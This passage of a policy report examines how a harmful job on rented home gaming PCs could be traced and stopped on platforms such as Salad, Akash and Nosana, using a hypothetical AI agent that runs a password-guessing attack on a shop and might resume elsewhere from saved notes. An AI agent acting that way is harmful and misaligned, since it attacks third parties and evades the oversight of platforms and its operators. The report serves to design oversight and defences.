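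Hosts are poorly placed to help, because platforms punish them for inspecting customers' jobs. Lium, another network that rents out computers, has a rule called *Rental Workload Privacy* that since 19 August 2026 has made unauthorised access to a customer's container punishable by a permanent ban. Hosts who need access must contact Lium's staff first. This is a reasonable way to protect buyers, but a platform with such a rule can't also count on its hosts to inspect jobs. A host could watch the traffic at their own router, which would usually show where a job connects but not what it sends.

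The payment company might notice a stolen card before anyone notices the harmful job. But a genuine $100 payment for computing looks like any other purchase.

Salad is better placed to notice a harmful job. An earlier version of its terms for buyers gave it the right to monitor jobs but didn't require it to, and its intrusion detector mainly looks for tampering by hosts. Salad could count how many connections each job makes, but its guides don't mention this.

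### How the complaint would reach the buyer's account

The shop would start by looking up who runs each address. Public registers list an abuse contact for every block of internet addresses. According to IPinfo, a company that publishes such records, Salad has its own block with an abuse contact. But the 20 PCs use addresses belonging to their home internet providers, so the lookup would show those providers and not Salad.

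Many complaints would probably get no further. In *Taking steps to end traffic from abusive cloud providers*, Iaso advises website owners that reporting residential addresses is ineffective. Iaso recommends reporting commercial addresses instead, because the customer is breaking the cloud company's terms, and says to expect a reply within two business days. Even if a home internet provider replied that quickly, the agent would already have spent its $100.

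If a provider does forward the complaint, it goes to the subscriber, who has to realise that the Salad app might be the cause. The host then has little time to save evidence. According to an older Salad support guide, the app kept its main logs on the PC for seven days and its readings of the graphics card's temperature and use for one day. If the complaint took two weeks to arrive, both would be gone, though the earnings history might still show a container job that night. Hosts can open the log folder from the app's menu and copy it as soon as they suspect a problem.

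The host can then contact Salad, which has a "Report abuse" link on its legal page. The shop could also use the link if it knew that Salad was involved.

A host's report would be easier for Salad to trace than the shop's. The host has an account, so Salad can identify the PC and check which container was running on it at the time. The shop has only an internet address and a time, so Salad would need a record of which PC was using that address then. Salad's servers presumably receive the address whenever the app connects to them, but the company hasn't said whether it stores past addresses.

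Databay, which sells access to residential IP addresses, warns in *Report Abuse* that it may not be able to identify a customer from an address and a time. Its gateway logs count requests by destination but don't record which household's address each connection used. A company can therefore accept abuse reports but be unable to trace some of them.

The 20 complaints might go to a dozen internet providers, but only one has to reach Salad. Once Salad finds the buyer's account, it can see the other 19 replicas and stop them too.

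### What Salad's logs would show

According to Salad's January 2026 guide, *Container Logs*, the company stores whatever a job writes to its standard output, the text a program would normally show on a screen, for up to 90 days. Each entry includes the PC's unique ID, the time on the PC's clock, and the time when Axiom, which stores the logs for Salad, received the entry. Axiom's time is a useful check because a gaming PC's clock may be wrong, and two buyers' jobs could run only a few minutes apart.

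However, the buyer chooses what the program prints. A job could try thousands of passwords without adding a line to the log, and the guide doesn't mention a separate record of the websites a job contacts. Keeping logs for longer would help a slow police investigation, but only if the program had printed something relevant. Verda, another cloud company, keeps container logs indefinitely, even after the customer has deleted the job. Long retention also puts privacy at risk, since an honest buyer's program may print prompts from the buyer's own customers.

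The victim of a spam job might find the Salad ID of the PC that ran it in their own logs. Salad sets each container's hostname, the name a computer uses for itself on a network, to that ID, and mail software often sends its hostname when it connects to another server. A web request to the shop wouldn't normally include the ID.

Salad's billing records are probably still the best evidence. The company would need the history of the whole group of replicas, since Salad gives a container a new instance ID whenever it moves to another PC. Salad doesn't say how long it keeps this history. It should keep the history longer than the printed logs, because a complaint that passes through an internet provider, a host and a lawyer could easily take more than 90 days.

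There are no public figures for how many complaints Salad receives, how fast it answers them or how many jobs it removes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone reads the reports sent through its "Report abuse" link. Scaleway, a French cloud company, at least publishes instructions for reporting abuse and separate contacts for European authorities.

### Who can stop what

A host who closes the Salad app ends one of the job's 20 replicas. Salad's software treats this as an ordinary interruption and starts a replacement on another PC. If all 20 hosts closed the app, the agent would lose some time while PCs in 20 other households downloaded the container, and the harmful job would then run on those PCs.

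The shop can block the IP addresses it has seen, but each replacement replica has a new one. An internet provider can disconnect a household, but that too stops only one replica. The payment company can refuse the buyer's next payment, but the job can keep running until the $100 already paid to Salad is used up.

Salad can end all 20 replicas, close the account and refuse to start the container again, probably without proof of a crime. Its terms for buyers, before an update on 29 September 2026, allowed it to refuse to process a buyer's data or software "for any or no reason" and to remove access without notice. If the update kept these powers, Salad can act on a credible complaint within minutes.

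Stopping the job may not stop the agent for good. If the agent kept its notes with an outside storage company, whoever runs it could load them on another platform and continue. Salad could warn the storage company and other platforms, but Salad may not know which ones the agent uses.

### Removing a job from a token-based network

On Akash Network, which is token-based, buyers rent computers from independent providers, mostly data centres. The buyer describes the resources a job needs, and providers bid to run it. A blockchain records the agreement, called a lease, and pays the provider from the buyer's deposit.

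Under Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a specification completed in June 2026, a lease can end when the buyer or the provider closes it or when the deposit runs out. The specification gives no one else the power to close a lease. A provider can therefore remove a job from its own machines, but only the buyer can remove it from every provider's machines.

A buyer can also make it harder for a provider to drop a job by requiring a notice period of between one hour and 30 days. Providers that don't offer it can't bid. A provider that has agreed to a notice period must announce that it wants to end the lease and then wait, and the blockchain rejects any attempt to close the lease until the period is over. The delay is meant to give buyers time to move their work before planned maintenance, but the specification makes no exception for abuse. A provider could presumably still shut down a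 harmful job because it controls its own hardware, but the lease would stay open on the blockchain.

Other providers might not learn why the job ended. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists four reasons a provider can record, none of which means abuse: technical instability, planned decommissioning, a buyer who didn't send the job's details in time, and an unspecified reason. After the provider closes the lease, the buyer has to send a command to reopen bidding, and an agent with the buyer's key could send it.

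According to Akash Network's *Operations*, providers can block specific container images. This would stop an exact copy of a job the provider already knew was harmful, but each provider has to maintain its own block. The network's governance process could presumably change the rules for everyone, but a vote would be far too slow to stop a job that lasts 28 hours.

Gaming PCs join Akash through a more centralised system. Akash Network's *Akash HomeNode* describes a first version in which home PCs connect to clusters of machines, and the core team at Overclock Labs runs the computers that control those clusters. This makes the core team the provider, so it should be able to end a job on any home PC in its clusters. The design also routes all job traffic through the control computers, which might let the team block a job's connections.

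For a host, then, HomeNode is more like Salad than its blockchain would suggest. The main difference is that a buyer whom the core team removes can still rent from any other provider on Akash, and the team has no documented way to prevent this. The designers also left open whether home PCs could join without permission and whether other people might run clusters later, so this could change.

Nosana, a token-based network on the Solana blockchain, may have a more general off switch. An older version of its documentation lists commands called "Quit Admin", "Clean Admin" and "Close Admin", next to ordinary versions for buyers and hosts. Their names suggest that someone with a special key can end a run, remove a job's entry or close a whole market. The documentation doesn't identify the key holder. Nosana's *Interface*, a newer list, includes commands to stop a running job and to withdraw a job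 from the marketplace.

Nosana's public records are better than Salad's for tracing a complaint. Each job's entry lists the wallet of the project that posted it, the machine that ran it, and its start and finish times. A host could find the buyer's wallet without asking anyone, but wouldn't have the buyer's name.

### Whether oversight through cloud companies works for small jobs

Several researchers have proposed that governments supervise AI through cloud companies, because many developers need to rent chips and relatively few companies can supply them in large numbers. The proposals described earlier for identity checks on large buyers are part of this research.

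The basic approach would work on Salad because every buyer has an account there and Salad can stop all of a buyer's replicas. A regulator who had traced a harmful job to Salad would know which company to ask for records and order to end the job.

The research is less helpful for finding the job. A large training run is conspicuous because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But twenty RTX 4090s score about 106,000 on the measure used in the US rule of November 2026, less than 1% of the rule's threshold. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many students and small companies.

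The amount of computing a small job uses is a poor guide to how much harm it does. An AI agent that tries stolen passwords may use fewer graphics cards than a company that transcribes lectures. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes concentrating on the most advanced models, which makes sense if the concern is who can build them, but this case involves a model that anyone can download.

Carefully checking a small job would also cost a lot relative to what the customer pays, as identity checks do for small purchases. The research therefore supports making platforms like Salad responsible for tracing and stopping jobs, but it gives little reason to expect them to spot small harmful jobs from the amount of computing used.

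### What further safeguards would achieve

Salad could use software to classify jobs by their use of the graphics card, memory and network. The software would probably catch a buyer who declared a transcription job but mined cryptocurrency, and nobody would have to read prompts. It would still have trouble telling an agent from a chatbot.

Classification software would also produce false alarms. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful, and the software flags 95% of the harmful jobs and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Reviewing the flagged jobs at $5 each would cost about $5,500, or 5.5 cents for each of the 100,000 jobs. Salad could afford that, but reviewers would often have to look inside a job to decide whether it was harmful, which brings back the privacy problem. Classification is therefore better for choosing which jobs to examine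 than for shutting them down automatically.

Limiting outgoing traffic to the list of permitted destinations suggested earlier would do more in this case, because the first login attempt would fail. A cap on the number of websites a job can contact wouldn't stop an attack on a single shop. Salad could apply the list to new accounts and relax it after a month of paid use and an identity check. Honest web scrapers would have to meet those conditions first, but most buyers who only make images would hardly notice. The list wouldn't stop a buyer who behaved well for the first month, or an agent that used the gamers' graphics cards only to run its model and contacted the shop from somewhere else.

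Salad already limits how many replicas an organisation can have, so it could start new buyers with a quota of three or four. The agent would then have used a few households instead of 20. This would barely inconvenience honest buyers if Salad raised the quota quickly, but a determined buyer could open several accounts unless Salad checked buyers' identities.

Another proposal is to require a named person to be responsible for every job that runs autonomously. This would work best for honest customers who lose control of an agent. Salad could phone the person at 3 a.m. instead of emailing an account that the agent might be reading. To find forgotten agents, Salad could also ask the person every few weeks to confirm that they still want the job, and stop it if nobody answers.

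The buyer in this case would enter a false name, so Salad would have to verify the person. It would also have to rely on buyers to declare which jobs are autonomous. A company might also name a junior employee who has no power to stop the agent. The rule should therefore require that the named person can stop the job and answer for it. A company that already has such a person could name them in a few minutes.

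Better records would be the cheapest improvement. For each container, Salad would need to keep the PC's ID and internet address, the start and end times, and the buyer's account. If 16,000 PCs each ran five containers a day and each entry took 200 bytes, a year of records would take up less than 6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Salad could then trace the shop's complaint even if no host came forward, though the records wouldn't prevent harmful jobs.

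A list of every website each job contacted would be much larger and more sensitive than the basic records. Salad could keep the list for a few weeks and the basic records for a year or two. It would have to protect both, because a thief could use them to find out which households run which customers' jobs.

Platforms could also share lists of banned buyers. If Salad banned the person behind the password attack, Vast.ai could refuse the same payment card, wallet or identity document. Shared lists would depend on good identity checks, because anyone can create a new wallet for free. If one company banned a buyer by mistake, that buyer could lose access to all of them, so each entry would need evidence, an expiry date and a way to appeal. The companies would also need legal advice on privacy and competition law, which may be the largest cost.

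Labels that hosts can read would mainly help after the fact. If a host's PC was labeled as transcribing audio, and a shop then blocked the household for trying passwords, the host would have good reason to complain. The label wouldn't reveal the attack while it was happening, because the host couldn't check whether the label was true. Nosana tells developers that a buyer uploads a job's description to IPFS, a public file-sharing network, before posting the job. Hosts who can read that description know more than a Salad host does, but the buyer still writes the description.

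If Salad could add only two of these safeguards, it should choose the basic records and the list of permitted destinations for new accounts. The records would make complaints traceable, and the list would have prevented this attack without requiring Salad to recognise an agent.

### Questions for someone deciding whether to host

- **What does the platform ask of a new buyer?** Open the buyer's sign-up page and see what it requires before payment. Anything it doesn't ask for there, it may never ask a small buyer for.
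- **Can jobs contact any website from your address?** Look for the answer in the networking guide for buyers, which may be more detailed than the one for hosts.
- **Does your internet contract allow this?** Search it for "resale" and "commercial use", or ask the provider in writing.
- **Will anyone answer a complaint?** Before installing the app, ask the abuse team how it would trace a job from a date and time, and note how long it takes to reply.
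- **What evidence would you have?** After the first paid job, check whether the earnings history shows when it started and ended, and how far back the app's logs go.
- **Do you make a profit?** Measure the PC's electricity use with a plug-in meter for a week and compare the cost with your earnings.

### Questions for a platform or regulator

- **Can the platform trace an address?** Give its staff a household's internet address and a time from 100 days ago, and see whether they can identify the buyer's account.
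- **How fast can it stop a job everywhere?** Run a harmless test job on 20 PCs, order its removal and time how long it takes until the last replica stops and no replacement starts.
- **How many buyers could a court find?** Count the share of last month's computing hours that went to buyers whose identity the platform had verified.
- **What happens to abuse reports?** Publish the number received, the number that led to a removal and the typical time to a decision.
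- **Can a banned buyer come back?** Have a tester whose account the platform has closed try to open another with the same card or wallet.
- **On a token-based network, who holds the admin keys?** Ask the holder to stop a test job that somebody else has posted, and check the result on the blockchain.
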